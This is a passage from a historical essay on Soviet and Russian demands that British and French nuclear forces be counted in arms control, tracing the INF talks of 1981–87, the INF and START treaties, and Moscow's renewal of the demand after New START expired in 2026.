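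The two delegations later disagreed about who had made the next proposal. In the American version, Kvitsinsky told Nitze privately that Moscow would accept equal reductions of 572 warheads if the United States proposed them. The Americans would cancel their deployment, the Soviets would remove 572 existing warheads, and later talks would deal with compensating Moscow for the British and French forces. Zadra dates this conversation to 13 November. Four days later, the Soviets sent notes to NATO capitals attributing the offer to the United States. Kvitsinsky later wrote that the offer was Nitze's, and that Washington had been looking for a way to compensate Moscow tacitly without annoying London and Paris. Nitze denied this and, according to his biography, lost all respect for Kvitsinsky over the episode.

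The number of SS-20s left under this plan depends on which warheads Moscow chose to remove. If they all came from SS-20s, it would have had to scrap 191 and kept 52 in Europe. But it could have started with its old single-warhead missiles, which it was replacing anyway. An earlier estimate in Time's *In a bid for European support, Moscow drops hints of a compromise* implies there were about 280 of these. If Moscow still had that many to scrap, it could have removed 572 warheads and kept about 145 SS-20s, the same number as under Andropov's May offer.

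The United States made one more proposal before the talks ended, although Schroeder calls the equal cuts the last one. On 15 November it suggested a limit of 420 warheads for each superpower worldwide, the number Andropov had proposed for Soviet missiles in Europe alone. Moscow would have had to scrap every SS-20 in Asia to keep 140 in Europe, and it refused. On 22 November the West German parliament approved the deployment by 286 votes to 226. Parts for the first Pershing IIs arrived the next day, and the Soviet delegation walked out.

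The table shows what each offer would have left. The Soviet figures assume that Moscow would have kept SS-20s and scrapped its older missiles. Britain and France would have kept their 162 missiles in every case.

| Offer | American launchers | American warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement (SS-20s in Europe, May 1983; full NATO deployment) | 224 | 572 | 243 | 729 |
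| Zero option, November 1981* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Soviet ceiling of 300 | 45, including aircraft | Not fixed | 300, including aircraft | Up to 900 on missiles |
| Walk in the woods, July 1982 | 75 | 300 | 75 | 225 |
| Andropov, December 1982 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 486 |
| Reagan's interim offer, March 1983* | Not fixed | 50–450 | 16–150 | 50–450 |
| Andropov, May 1983 | 0 | 0 | 145 | 435 |
| Andropov, August 1983 | 0 | 0 | 162 | 486 |
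| Andropov, October 1983 | 0 | 0 | 140 | 420 |
| Equal cuts of 572, November 1983 | 0 | 0 | 52–145 | 156–435 |
| American offer, November 1983* | Not fixed | 420 | 140 | 420 |

\* Worldwide limits. The others apply to Europe only.

### A real grievance or a way to keep American missiles out?

There is a good case that the demand was sincere and that it stood in the way of an agreement. Soviet negotiators had complained about British and French forces since 1969, years before the SS-20 appeared. During 1983 Andropov made concessions on counting warheads, destroying surplus missiles, aircraft and Asia, but he did not give up the claim to match British and French forces in any public offer. If he had seen it only as a bargaining chip, one might have expected him to trade it as the deployment date approached. His complaint that the American proposals would leave the Soviet Union "disarmed" in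 the face of British and French missiles also had some basis. It ignored the thousands of warheads on Soviet strategic missiles, but the zero option would have left the Soviet Union with nothing in the medium-range category as Moscow defined it.

However, a government that wanted only compensation would not have needed to keep the Americans at zero. If A is the number of American missiles in Europe and B the number of British and French ones, a matching rule gives the Soviet Union a total of:

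S = A + B

This works for any value of A. If the United States had deployed 100 missiles, Moscow could have asked for 262. It could have answered Reagan's interim offer by proposing a number for the United States and asking for 162 more for itself. Washington would have refused, but the demand would then have been only for compensation. Instead, Moscow made offers in which A was zero. The one partial exception was the original ceiling of 300, but the remaining American aircraft would have taken up the whole allowance.

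Vadim Zagladin, a Soviet party official, said as much at the time. He told the Italian newspaper La Repubblica that if the Americans deployed 30 or 40 Pershings instead of 108, "it would be the same for the USSR". An American government paper from about March 1983, in the Reagan Library's *Propaganda, Communication, Media, etc* folder, quotes the interview. The paper also forecast that Moscow would begin making serious-looking proposals in the summer, all of which would require NATO to postpone the deployment. Andropov did later make more detailed offers, but he asked NATO to cancel the deployment rather than postpone it. The forecast is weaker evidence than Zagladin's remark because it came from officials who already distrusted Soviet motives.

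Moscow could have had military reasons for this position. If Soviet generals believed that Pershing IIs could destroy their command posts within minutes, even 30 would have alarmed them, and no number of extra SS-20s would have removed the danger. But this was an objection to American missiles, and it would have applied equally if Britain and France had had no nuclear weapons. It also applied much less to cruise missiles, which took hours to arrive and which Moscow also refused to accept.

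The proposal for equal cuts of 572 suggests that Soviet leaders could do without open recognition of their claim to compensation for British and French forces, but it does not prove that they would have given up the SS-20s they wanted as compensation. If Kvitsinsky made the proposal, Moscow was willing to put off compensation to stop the American deployment, though it had never been willing to accept American missiles to get compensation. But the cuts could have left about 145 SS-20s in Europe, so Moscow might have received its allowance without anyone mentioning Britain or France. Kvitsinsky described the plan in much those terms, although he said it was Nitze's.

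The evidence that Moscow wanted to divide NATO is more circumstantial. According to a Soviet assessment held by the National Security Archive, America's allies were far from fully sharing its policy of confrontation, and Reagan's assertiveness was sharpening the differences between them. The assessment listed the British Labour Party's support for nuclear disarmament among developments that were "not just little things". This shows that Soviet officials followed Western disagreements closely and thought they could benefit from them, but it does not show that they designed the demand to cause such disagreements.

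Jones argued more specifically that Soviet leaders wanted a separate force of European missiles, outside the balance with the United States, that could threaten West Germany. He noted that they preferred to announce their missile policies in Bonn or to West German journalists, and had sent an expert on the country to Geneva. Matching Britain and France gave them a reason to keep such a force. The demand could also have turned West Germans against London and Paris, since Moscow cited British and French weapons to justify the missiles aimed at West Germany. If this was the plan, it failed, because Bonn accepted the American missiles and all three Western nuclear powers rejected the demand throughout.

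The walk in the woods is the best available test of these two explanations because the negotiators set the demand aside. According to Strobe Talbott, as Schroeder reports him, Kvitsinsky was acting strictly on Moscow's instructions. If so, the Soviet government was at least willing in July 1982 to explore a treaty that gave it no open compensation for British and French forces, which makes it harder to argue that the demand was an absolute condition. The treaty would also have allowed 300 American missiles in Europe, which counts against the idea that Moscow's only aim was to prevent any deployment. Moscow could have sent Kvitsinsky to find out what the United States might concede without intending to accept it. But Talbott pointed out that Nitze had no such instructions from Washington, so Moscow could learn only how far Nitze himself would go.

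Moscow's eventual refusal does not show which explanation is right. The package did not compensate it for British and French forces and also let American missiles into Europe, so either objection would have been enough. The American refusal is more informative. Boverie was worried about the zero option, and the negotiator who remembered his relief was worried about the Pershing II. Neither objected to a concession over British and French forces, because the plan made none. Even without the dispute over allied forces, Washington was not ready to accept 75 SS-20s and give up the Pershing II, its fastest missile.

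By 1983 the American position had softened, and an agreement might have been easier to reach without the Soviet demand. But the superpowers would still have had to settle whether any American missiles could be in Europe. Reagan's interim offer allowed some, and Andropov's offers allowed none. An allowance for British and French forces could have justified a larger Soviet force, but an agreement would still have required Moscow to accept some American missiles or Washington to accept a Soviet monopoly. The 1987 treaty avoided that choice by eliminating the missiles on both sides, which Moscow could accept only after it stopped asking for an allowance.

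## Why Moscow dropped the demand, 1985–1991

The missile talks reopened in Geneva on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader. As in 1983, Moscow wanted no American missiles in Europe and enough SS-20s to match Britain and France. But NATO had since gone ahead with its deployment. By the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's count, the United States had 102 missiles installed in Europe at the end of 1984, and the Soviet Union had at least 396 SS-20 launchers. Moscow could no longer stop the American missiles from arriving, so it had to offer something for their removal. Over the next two years it gave up its claim to an allowance for British and French forces.

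### From an allowance to a freeze

The first Soviet offers of 1985 still tied the number of SS-20s in Europe to the number of British and French missiles. On 30 September the Soviet delegation proposed a package whose missile terms, as it later explained them, would have left 178 SS-20s in Europe, equal to the latest Soviet count of British and French missiles. That count had risen since 1983 by 16, the number of missiles one additional French submarine would carry. Moscow credited the British and French missiles with 530 warheads. Western figures suggest about 340, and matching that number of warheads would have justified only 112 SS-20s.

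Gorbachev changed his approach in Paris on 3 October, when he proposed direct talks with Britain and France about their forces. The French had said that nobody could discuss their weapons without them, and Gorbachev now agreed, saying in a speech, "This stands to reason" (quoted in Schroeder). The proposal addressed the American objection that Washington could not bargain over weapons it did not command. It would also have left Britain and France negotiating separately with a much stronger power. Arms control specialists told the Los Angeles Times (1985) that Gorbachev might want to widen divisions within NATO. Britain and France both declined the proposal.

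A week later the Soviet delegation in Geneva again asked for SS-20s to match the British and French forces, with no American missiles. Then, on 14 October, it informally suggested something new. The United States could keep 100 to 120 cruise missiles in Europe, at least for a time, but no Pershing IIs. The Soviet Union would keep as many warheads on its missiles there as the United States, Britain and France had together. By the Soviet count, that meant:

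100 + 530 = 630 warheads, or 210 SS-20s

120 + 530 = 650 warheads, or 216 SS-20s

Moscow had 243 SS-20s in Europe, so it would have removed about 30. The offer accepted some American missiles and added an allowance for British and French forces, a combination Moscow had never proposed in 1983. This suggests that Soviet leaders wanted the allowance for its own sake, not only to keep American missiles out. But they still described zero American missiles as their final goal, and the arrangement would have lasted only until they reached it.

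On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev announced a plan to abolish all nuclear weapons by the end of the century. In the first stage the superpowers would eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe, and the Soviet Union would not keep any SS-20s there to offset British and French missiles. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, told the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that leaving the allied missiles out of the count would be "a monumental breakthrough" if it happened.

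Moscow's conditions were that Britain and France promise not to build up their forces and that the United States stop supplying strategic or medium-range missiles to other countries. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* places the British and French freeze in the plan's second stage, from 1990. In Geneva, however, Soviet negotiators treated the freeze as a condition of the first stage.

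These conditions would have restricted Britain and France more than compensation would have. Andropov's offers would have let both countries expand their forces, with the United States or West Germany bearing the consequences. A freeze at 1986 levels would have held them to fewer than a third of the 1,122 warheads they were planning. The ban on American supplies would have stopped Britain from buying Trident, and so from replacing Polaris when its submarines wore out. In May and June the Soviet delegation added that Moscow would not ratify a missile treaty without a formal British and French pledge. Either country could then have blocked an agreement between the superpowers by refusing to sign the pledge.

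The plan's origins help explain why Moscow could drop the allowance so suddenly. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the plan to the Soviet General Staff, where Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had secretly set a small group to work on it in the spring of 1985. A Soviet general who dealt with arms control later recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that the Americans would probably refuse, but that if they accepted, the Soviet Union could make full use of its advantage in conventional weapons. Akhromeyev hoped to remove every Western nuclear weapon from Europe, so he had little reason to insist on keeping 178 SS-20s.

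Moscow softened its demand for a freeze within six months. Eduard Shevardnadze, who had replaced Gromyko as foreign minister, came to London in July 1986 during what Western officials called a "charm offensive", according to the newspaper article *Soviets put a smile into peace talk*. On 16 July he said that a freeze need not affect British and French modernisation plans. That could make sense for a freeze on launchers, but not for one on warheads.

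By early September the condition had disappeared from private talks between American and Soviet experts. On 25 September the Soviet delegation in Geneva formally dropped the freeze and its objection to existing American cooperation with allies on strategic weapons. It proposed an interim limit of 100 warheads in Europe for each superpower. Each SS-20 carried three warheads, so the Soviet Union could have kept 33 of the missiles there, with no extra ones to offset British and French forces.

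### Reykjavik

Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Soviet negotiators in Geneva had already dropped compensation completely, although Schroeder describes the summit as the first time Moscow appeared ready to do so. At Reykjavik, Gorbachev extended the concession to cover the elimination of all medium-range missiles in Europe. Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* recounts that his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev disliked the instructions drafted by Akhromeyev and two senior diplomats because they would not surprise Reagan. Chernyaev advised Gorbachev to propose eliminating the missiles in Europe and to set aside British and French forces, and Gorbachev adopted most of his suggestions.

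Gorbachev expected something in return. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first afternoon records him telling Reagan that the Soviets had set aside the British and French systems and that "This was a concession." He had also left out American forward-based systems, and he asked why the United States could not take a single step to meet Soviet concerns. He wanted Reagan to accept zero missiles in Europe and leave the SS-20s in Asia for later. Reagan refused, because the missiles in Asia could be moved back to Europe. They eventually agreed on no missiles in Europe and 100 warheads each elsewhere, with the Soviet warheads in Soviet Asia and the American ones in the United States.

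Afterwards Gorbachev gave the allies more than they had asked for. A British minister told Parliament that Gorbachev had said at a press conference on 12 October that British and French forces should be left out of the superpower talks, should remain independent and "could be further increased and improved" (Hansard (1986)). Moscow sent its chief negotiator, Viktor Karpov, to NATO capitals to explain the change. He saw Thatcher on 14 October, and The Press' *Soviets still hope for N-arms accord* (1986) reported that Mitterrand would fly to London two days later to discuss the summit and the British and French deterrents with her.

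By the end of the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Britain and France had more to fear from Washington than from Moscow. On the first afternoon Reagan had proposed a treaty that would lead to eliminating all offensive ballistic missiles, and on the second day the Americans offered to complete this by 1996. Britain and France relied almost entirely on ballistic missiles for their deterrents, and Britain was about to buy its next ones from the United States. If the Americans scrapped their own Tridents, it was hard to see how they could go on supplying and maintaining Britain's. Reagan also told Gorbachev that missile defences would protect both superpowers against the missiles of third countries. He was presumably not thinking of Britain and France, but Soviet defences built for that purpose would have stopped their missiles too.

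Most allied governments had already opposed Gorbachev's January plan. That month, George Shultz told his officials that the British, French, Dutch and Belgians were trying to talk Reagan out of abolishing nuclear weapons. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, Helmut Kohl was almost the only allied leader who did not object. Thatcher wrote in her memoirs that learning how far the Americans had been willing to go at Reykjavik felt like an earthquake beneath her feet. SLDinfo's *Lessons from an INF Anniversary* notes that after the summit she told the Soviets that Britain meant to remain a nuclear power indefinitely.

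On 15 November Thatcher met Reagan at Camp David. Their joint statement gave priority to an INF agreement and a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons, and Reagan used it to confirm his support for the Trident sale. Three days later a Foreign Office minister told Parliament that the government hoped negotiators would build on the progress at Reykjavik. He mentioned the same two measures but not the abolition of ballistic missiles (Hansard (1986)).

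The Americans never had to carry out their offer, because the summit ended without a treaty. Gorbachev insisted that research on Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned missile shield, stay in the laboratory, and Reagan refused.

### The package comes apart

Moscow now refused to conclude the missile agreement until Washington accepted limits on SDI. This link mattered particularly to the Soviet Defence Ministry. According to Savranskaya and Blanton, the ministry had accepted zero in Europe, with British and French forces left out, only as part of a package with strategic and space weapons. If Gorbachev signed a separate missile treaty, the military would have given up the SS-20s and the allowance for British and French forces without getting the limits on SDI that it expected in return.

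By early 1987 Gorbachev was less worried about SDI. Soviet scientists had told him it was unlikely to work, and Reagan had less than two years left in office. On 25 February Alexander Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, argued in a memorandum that Gorbachev would have to sign a separate missile treaty soon if he wanted a strategic one while Reagan was still president.

The Politburo met the next day. According to its record of the meeting, *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987), Gorbachev warned that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he called this "a step backwards". Gorbachev also dismissed the prospect of war with Britain or France. For almost two decades Soviet governments had claimed a right to match every country whose missiles could reach them. If war with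 Britain or France was out of the question, the Soviet Union did not need extra missiles to deter them.

Gorbachev announced the separate treaty on 28 February. On 2 March Akhromeyev confirmed that Moscow was not asking for British and French forces to be taken into account, but said that London and Paris would eventually be called on to join the disarmament process. Moscow had already withdrawn its compensation demand in the INF talks the previous autumn, and it now stopped making that concession depend on SDI. Schroeder treats this later step as the end of the demand.

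| Date | What Moscow wanted for British and French forces | American missiles allowed in Europe |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1985 | 178 SS-20s to match them | None |
| 14 October 1985 | Soviet warheads equal to the American, British and French total | 100–120 cruise missiles, for a time |
| 15 January 1986 | A freeze, and no American missile sales to allies | None |
| 16 July 1986 | A freeze that need not stop modernisation | None |
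| 25 September 1986 | Nothing | 100 warheads, on cruise missiles only |
| 11–12 October 1986 | Nothing, if Washington accepted limits on SDI | None |
| 28 February 1987 | Nothing | None |

### What changed Moscow's mind

Zubenko writes that Gorbachev stopped pressing the issue once the United States had accepted zero missiles on both sides, which would seem to leave no balance to compute. But Washington had proposed zero in 1981, and the old Soviet rule entitled Moscow to as many missiles as Britain and France had, even if the United States had none.

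The offer of 25 September 1986 is better evidence, because it would have left medium-range missiles in Europe. Moscow would have had about 100 warheads on its medium-range missiles there, facing 100 American warheads and roughly 340 British and French ones. By its own earlier standard, the Soviet Union would have been badly behind. Moscow thus gave up the allowance before the two leaders settled on zero. The later ban probably made the concession easier to defend at home. Once the superpowers had no medium-range missiles in Europe, Soviet officials could again describe British and French missiles as strategic and compare them with a much larger Soviet strategic force.

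Moscow's wish to remove the Pershing II explains more. Gorbachev called the missile "a gun pressed to our temple", and Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, names it and SDI as the Politburo's two main concerns. In October 1985 and September 1986, Moscow offered to let some cruise missiles stay in Europe but insisted that every Pershing II be removed. In 1983 it could still hope that protests in Western Europe would keep the missile out without Soviet concessions. Once the Pershing IIs were in place, they would stay for as long as Moscow held out for an allowance for British and French forces.

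The SS-20s that Moscow gave up in exchange had also lost much of their appeal. According to a Politburo record published by Der Spiegel and quoted in National Review, Gromyko, who had defended their deployment for years as foreign minister, called it "a major error in our European policy" on 8 October 1986. The United States had responded to the SS-20s by deploying its own missiles in West Germany. If the SS-20s were a liability, the right to keep some of them was worth less to Moscow.

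At the same meeting Gorbachev said the arms race was overloading the economy. Holloway quotes him as warning that the Soviet Union would lose a new round because it was "already at the limit of our possibilities". This helps explain why he wanted agreements, but it explains less well why he made this particular concession. The SS-20s were already built, so destroying them would save little, and the race he feared most was in space. Soviet experts preparing for Reykjavik estimated that the Soviet Union was four to five years behind the United States in research on space-based missile defence. Economic pressure affected the demand to count British and French forces mainly by making Gorbachev unwilling to let a secondary dispute hold up the rest of the talks.

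The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency attributed the outcome mainly to American persistence and allied solidarity. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the demand had indeed failed to divide NATO. The host countries had accepted the missiles, Britain and France had refused direct talks, and none of the governments that mattered had supported the freeze. This failure removed a tactical reason for the demand, but it cannot fully explain why Moscow dropped it, since Moscow had kept the demand up for two years after the first missiles arrived.

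Soviet leaders had also slowly come to see the threat differently. Savranskaya and Blanton report that General Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 cast doubt on the official plans for war in Europe. Soviet doctrine called for advances of 150 kilometres a day, but the studies found that even 50 was impossible on a nuclear battlefield and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation. Party doctrine still required planners to assume victory, and Moscow pressed its case over British and French forces hardest in the decade after these studies, so the new military thinking did not change policy by itself.

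Chernyaev wrote in his diary in January 1986 that Gorbachev had recognised that nobody would attack the Soviet Union "even if we disarm totally". In October Gorbachev told the Politburo that it could no longer treat security "from a purely arithmetical standpoint", as the Soviet claim to equal security had done from the start. His remark about Britain and France the following February came after the concession and may partly have been a justification for it, but it was consistent with what he had been saying privately for a year.

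The two strongest explanations depend on each other. The chance to remove the Pershing II gave Moscow a reason to drop the demand, and Gorbachev's view of the threat made that concession seem small. Brezhnev and Andropov had faced much the same British and French forces and could have prevented the Pershing II deployment by accepting the zero option in 1981–83, but they thought it conceded too much.

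### West Germany's 72 missiles

The question of allied weapons came back within two months, this time over West Germany's 72 Pershing 1A missiles, an older model than the Pershing II. The negotiators had widened the treaty to cover shorter-range missiles, which could fly between 500 and 1,000 kilometres, and the Pershing 1As fell in that range. Their warheads were American and under American control. On 27 April 1987 the Soviet delegation proposed for the first time that the treaty should cover these warheads.

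Moscow had a stronger case over West German missiles than it had ever had over British and French ones, because West Germany could not fire its missiles without American consent, while Britain and France could. A treaty that eliminated American warheads on American missiles but allowed them on German missiles of the same range would leave a gap. The United States still refused, as usual, to negotiate about its allies' systems or its cooperation with them.

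The dispute became more serious after 22 July, when Gorbachev accepted the worldwide elimination of both ranges of missile, known as the double global zero. Every other missile in these categories on either side would now go, leaving only the 72 German ones. Kohl got around the deadlock on 26 August by promising that West Germany would dismantle its Pershing 1As instead of modernising them as planned, provided the superpowers fully carried out their treaty. Savranskaya and Blanton imply that he had decided on this by early July.

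This got rid of the missiles without the treaty mentioning them. At first, Alexander Bessmertnykh, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, said that Washington must still promise to dispose of the warheads, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scrap Pershing Warheads, Soviets Insist*. He said that asking for an exception for its own warheads "would be unworthy of Washington". A White House spokesman replied that the warheads would not be part of the negotiations.

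Shultz and Shevardnadze settled the point in Washington in mid-September. Once West Germany ended its cooperation with the United States on the missiles, the Americans would withdraw the re-entry vehicles that held the warheads and eliminate them by the same procedures as their own. The United States added that this did not apply to other countries' forces or to its existing cooperation with allies. Both governments could claim to have kept their principles, since Washington had not negotiated about an ally's missiles and Moscow knew what would happen to the warheads.

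Soviet negotiators tried to reopen the question in October. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Insist That U.S. Missile Pact Include German Pershings* reported that they wanted to keep some of their shorter-range missiles until West Germany had dismantled the Pershing 1As. A Soviet diplomat said Moscow needed strict guarantees of "equal security". This was the old demand for compensation on a small scale, and it had a practical reason. The superpowers were about to agree to destroy their shorter-range missiles within 18 months and their longer-range ones within three years. Because Kohl had promised to act only after they had finished, West Germany might keep its 72 missiles for some time after the Soviet Union had destroyed its equivalents. The Americans rejected the proposal at once, and Moscow did not let it hold up the treaty.

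Kohl could make his promise because West Germany relied on American protection. The Pershing 1As were ageing, and West Germany could not have used them alone. British and French leaders regarded their own missiles as a last resort if American protection failed, and no Soviet concession on medium-range missiles would have led them to make a similar offer.

### The treaty of 1987

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019) notes that Moscow went beyond the American position on inspections, which had once seemed an insurmountable obstacle. The Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty did not reduce British or French nuclear forces or limit their growth.

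The Soviet military disliked several of these terms, and some officers saw the separate treaty as giving in to Reagan. In Savranskaya and Blanton's account, the bitterest quarrel was over the SS-23, a new Soviet missile. It had been tested to only 400 kilometres, so it should have escaped the ban. Gorbachev gave up all 239 of them in April 1987 without consulting Akhromeyev, and the defence minister, Sergei Sokolov, called it a "state crime". Officers were willing to risk party discipline over the SS-23 but apparently did not make a comparable stand over British and French missiles. This suggests that the General Staff minded losing the allowance less than two decades of Soviet statements would imply.

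Thatcher supported the treaty, but in passages from her memoirs that Barton quotes, she worried that removing the American missiles would weaken the link between American and European defence, which the missiles had been meant to strengthen. She also thought it might leave a gap in the range of NATO's nuclear responses. Britain had kept its own force out of the negotiations, but in return had to accept the zero option, which its officials had never wanted.

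### START and the Trident exemption

The strategic talks took four years longer. In October 1985 Moscow had revived its old definition of a strategic weapon, anything that could strike the other superpower's territory, and had proposed that each side cut its total by half. The Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986), a primer from a conservative American institute, gives the Soviet count as 3,364 American systems and 2,504 Soviet ones. More than 1,100 of the American systems were medium-range aircraft and missiles based in Europe or on carriers. Although Moscow was using its broadest definition, its count now left out British and French weapons.

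At Reykjavik Gorbachev also dropped the demand to count forward-based systems, and the two sides agreed on the main limits of the future treaty. START, signed in Moscow on 31 July 1991, allowed each side 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads under its counting rules. Zubenko maintains that the Soviet Union took British and French arsenals into account when it calculated the ceilings. Soviet planners may well have done so privately, and a limit of 6,000 warheads was easily high enough to allow for those arsenals. But the ceilings were equal, so the United States received the same allowance.

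The treaty did address Moscow's other long-standing complaint, that Washington could escape a limit by arming its allies. In Article XVI, each side promised not to take on international obligations that would conflict with the treaty. An attached agreed statement barred both sides from transferring strategic weapons limited by the treaty to other states. This was a gain for the Soviet Union, because SALT II had contained only a general promise not to circumvent its limits.

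Both texts, however, exempted "patterns of cooperation" in strategic weapons that already existed when the treaty was signed. This allowed Britain's purchase of Trident, the one transfer that Moscow had complained about since 1969 and tried to prohibit as recently as 1986. The rule would still have stopped Washington from starting a similar programme with West Germany or Japan.

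## Do small arsenals matter more as large ones shrink? Russia's demand since 2010

Gorbachev dropped the demand to count British and French forces, but without any agreement on whether they should count. Moscow still expected Britain and France to join the disarmament process eventually, and both had said they might do so after the superpowers made deep cuts. The American and Russian arsenals are now a fraction of their former size, and Russia has been raising the question again since 2013.

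### From 4 per cent to a third

In the mid-1980s Britain and France had about 340 warheads on their missiles, and the United States had about 8,800 for its own. New START, the treaty that the United States and Russia concluded in 2010, limited each of them to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Flatoff (2026), in *France to Increase Nuclear Force and European Nuclear Cooperation*, cites estimates by the Federation of American Scientists of about 290 French nuclear weapons and 225 British ones, or 515 in all. The two shares are:

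Mid-1980s: 340 ÷ 8,800 = 4 per cent

Under New START: 515 ÷ 1,550 = 33 per cent

These figures do not cover quite the same things. The older ones count only missile warheads and leave out bombers on both sides. The French figure of 290 includes weapons carried by aircraft as well as those on submarines, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. The British figure is an estimate of the whole stockpile, including warheads not on a submarine at any given time. New START's limit of 1,550 covered only deployed warheads and counted each heavy bomber as one, however many weapons it could carry. The 33 per cent is therefore too high as a measure of weapons ready for use. But even if Britain and France deployed only half of their 515 warheads, their share would be 17 per cent, about four times what it was in the mid-1980s.

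The share rose because the United States and Russia made deep cuts, not because Britain and France built up. The 515 figure exceeds the earlier 340 partly because it includes French air-launched weapons and British spares. CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* puts the French stockpile at more than 540 warheads before reductions began under Mitterrand, so France has since cut its arsenal by nearly half.

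Any further cut by the two large powers would raise the share again. If each has a limit of N warheads and Britain and France have B, Russia faces N + B with a force of N, a ratio of:

(N + B) ÷ N = 1 + B ÷ N

| | Warheads of one large power (N) | British and French warheads (B) | B ÷ N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1980s, missile warheads only | 8,800 | 340 | 4% |
| New START limit | 1,550 | 515 | 33% |
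| One-third below New START | 1,033 | 515 | 50% |
| Two-thirds below New START | 517 | 515 | 100% |

A country with thousands of warheads can largely ignore a few hundred more on the other side, but one with only a thousand has less to spare if it expects to lose some in a first strike and others to missile defences. Counting only strategic warheads, however, leaves out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START did not limit. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026), a commentary from a British defence institute, notes that Russia has a large lead in these weapons and that Britain and France have none. The Soviet argument had the same weakness when it compared strategic forces and ignored the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe.

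### How the demand came back

Zubenko found that the New START negotiators did not discuss the British and French arsenals. These were about the same size in 2010 as they are now, so the treaty's new limit already made them equal to a third of Russia's permitted force. If that ratio had been Moscow's only reason for wanting them counted, Moscow should have raised the issue in those talks.

Russia brought up British and French forces when President Obama proposed in June 2013 that the United States and Russia go up to a third below the New START limit. Russian officials were sceptical and linked further cuts to wider security concerns, including the arsenals of other nuclear states such as Britain and France. They repeated the point about any future treaty after the United States and Russia reached the New START ceilings in 2018. Both times, Moscow objected to the next reduction, not to the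 limit it had already accepted. This fits reasonably well with the idea that small arsenals matter more as large ones shrink.

The suspension of New START fits this idea less well, because nobody was proposing a lower limit at the time. President Putin announced in February 2023, a year into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that Russia would stop taking part in the treaty. According to TASS's *Russia is adamant British, French nuclear arsenals must be counted — Kremlin*, Moscow wanted to understand, before it returned, how the British and French arsenals would be accounted for. But it said it would keep to the numerical limits. The suspension mainly affected verification, since Russia stopped supplying data about its forces and had already halted inspections in 2022. The US State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within 1,550 deployed warheads during 2023 but could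 not confirm it.

That June Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, offered to discuss arms control "without preconditions" with Russia and the other nuclear-armed members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including Britain and France. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called the remarks "important and positive", but Russia formally refused in December. Flatoff and Kimball (2024), in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*, quote a note in which Russia blamed the war in Ukraine, NATO and American disregard for Russian security. The passages they quote do not mention British or French weapons. Sergei Lavrov, the foreign minister, said the following month that there was no basis for talks while Washington waged what he called a "hybrid war" against Russia.

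In September 2025 Putin offered to observe the New START limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. According to TASS, he attached no condition about Britain or France. Trump did not accept the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The United States had already left the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, so for the first time in decades no agreement limited the two largest arsenals. Lavrov said on 11 February that Russia would hold its strategic forces steady for now if the United States did too.

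Two days before the expiry, Peskov had told reporters that talks on a future system of strategic stability could not ignore Britain and France. "Without this, further discussions will definitely be impossible," he said. This was compatible with Putin's offer, because keeping an old limit for a year would not have reopened the question of which forces to count, whereas a new treaty would. Soviet leaders had made a similar distinction in the 1970s, when they signed agreements with high ceilings and left their demand to count British and French forces for later.

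Peskov was less absolute on 20 October. He said that Russia was the one to talk to the Americans, but that it would not be possible to set aside the nuclear potential of European countries, "first of all Great Britain and France", according to the Russian news agency RIA Novosti's *Песков ответил на вопрос о диалоге России и США по стратстабильности* (2026). On 17 November he called for urgent discussions, primarily between Russia and the United States as the two largest nuclear powers. He did not mention Britain or France in the comments published in RIA Novosti's *Контроль над вооружениями должен обсуждаться Россией и США, заявил Песков* (2026).

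Moscow still held to the demand. On 4 December Alexei Meshkov, a former ambassador to Paris who is now a senior member of the Russian upper house's foreign affairs committee, called it correct and fair. He said that if reductions ever resumed, it would be essential to add up the West's total potential (Алешин, 2026, *В Совете Федерации указали на рост ядерных арсеналов Франции и Британии*).

### What a combined limit would mean

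Russian officials have rarely explained how they would count the two arsenals. Zubenko regards this vagueness as a long-standing feature of Moscow's position and concludes that it often used the issue as a bargaining tool rather than a realistic aim. Meshkov's remark comes closest to a method. If Russia and the three Western nuclear powers each had a combined limit of 1,550, and all 515 British and French weapons counted, the United States would be left with:

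1,550 − 515 = 1,035 warheads

The State Department counted 1,419 deployed American warheads in its report of January 2024. Washington would have to remove 384 of them, more than a quarter, while Russia would not have to remove any. Washington could instead keep its own limit at 1,550 warheads and let Russia have 2,065. Either way, it would have to accept the inequality it refused in 1974 and 1983, and the gap would be larger than the 200 launchers Brezhnev asked for before Vladivostok.

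A combined limit would also require negotiators to agree on the size of the British and French forces, which both governments have made harder. Britain stopped publishing the number of warheads it deploys in 2021, and President Macron said on 2 March 2026 that France would no longer disclose figures for its arsenal. Andropov's estimate in 1983 was more than 100 warheads above the highest Western one, and negotiators today could disagree just as widely.

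### London and Paris now

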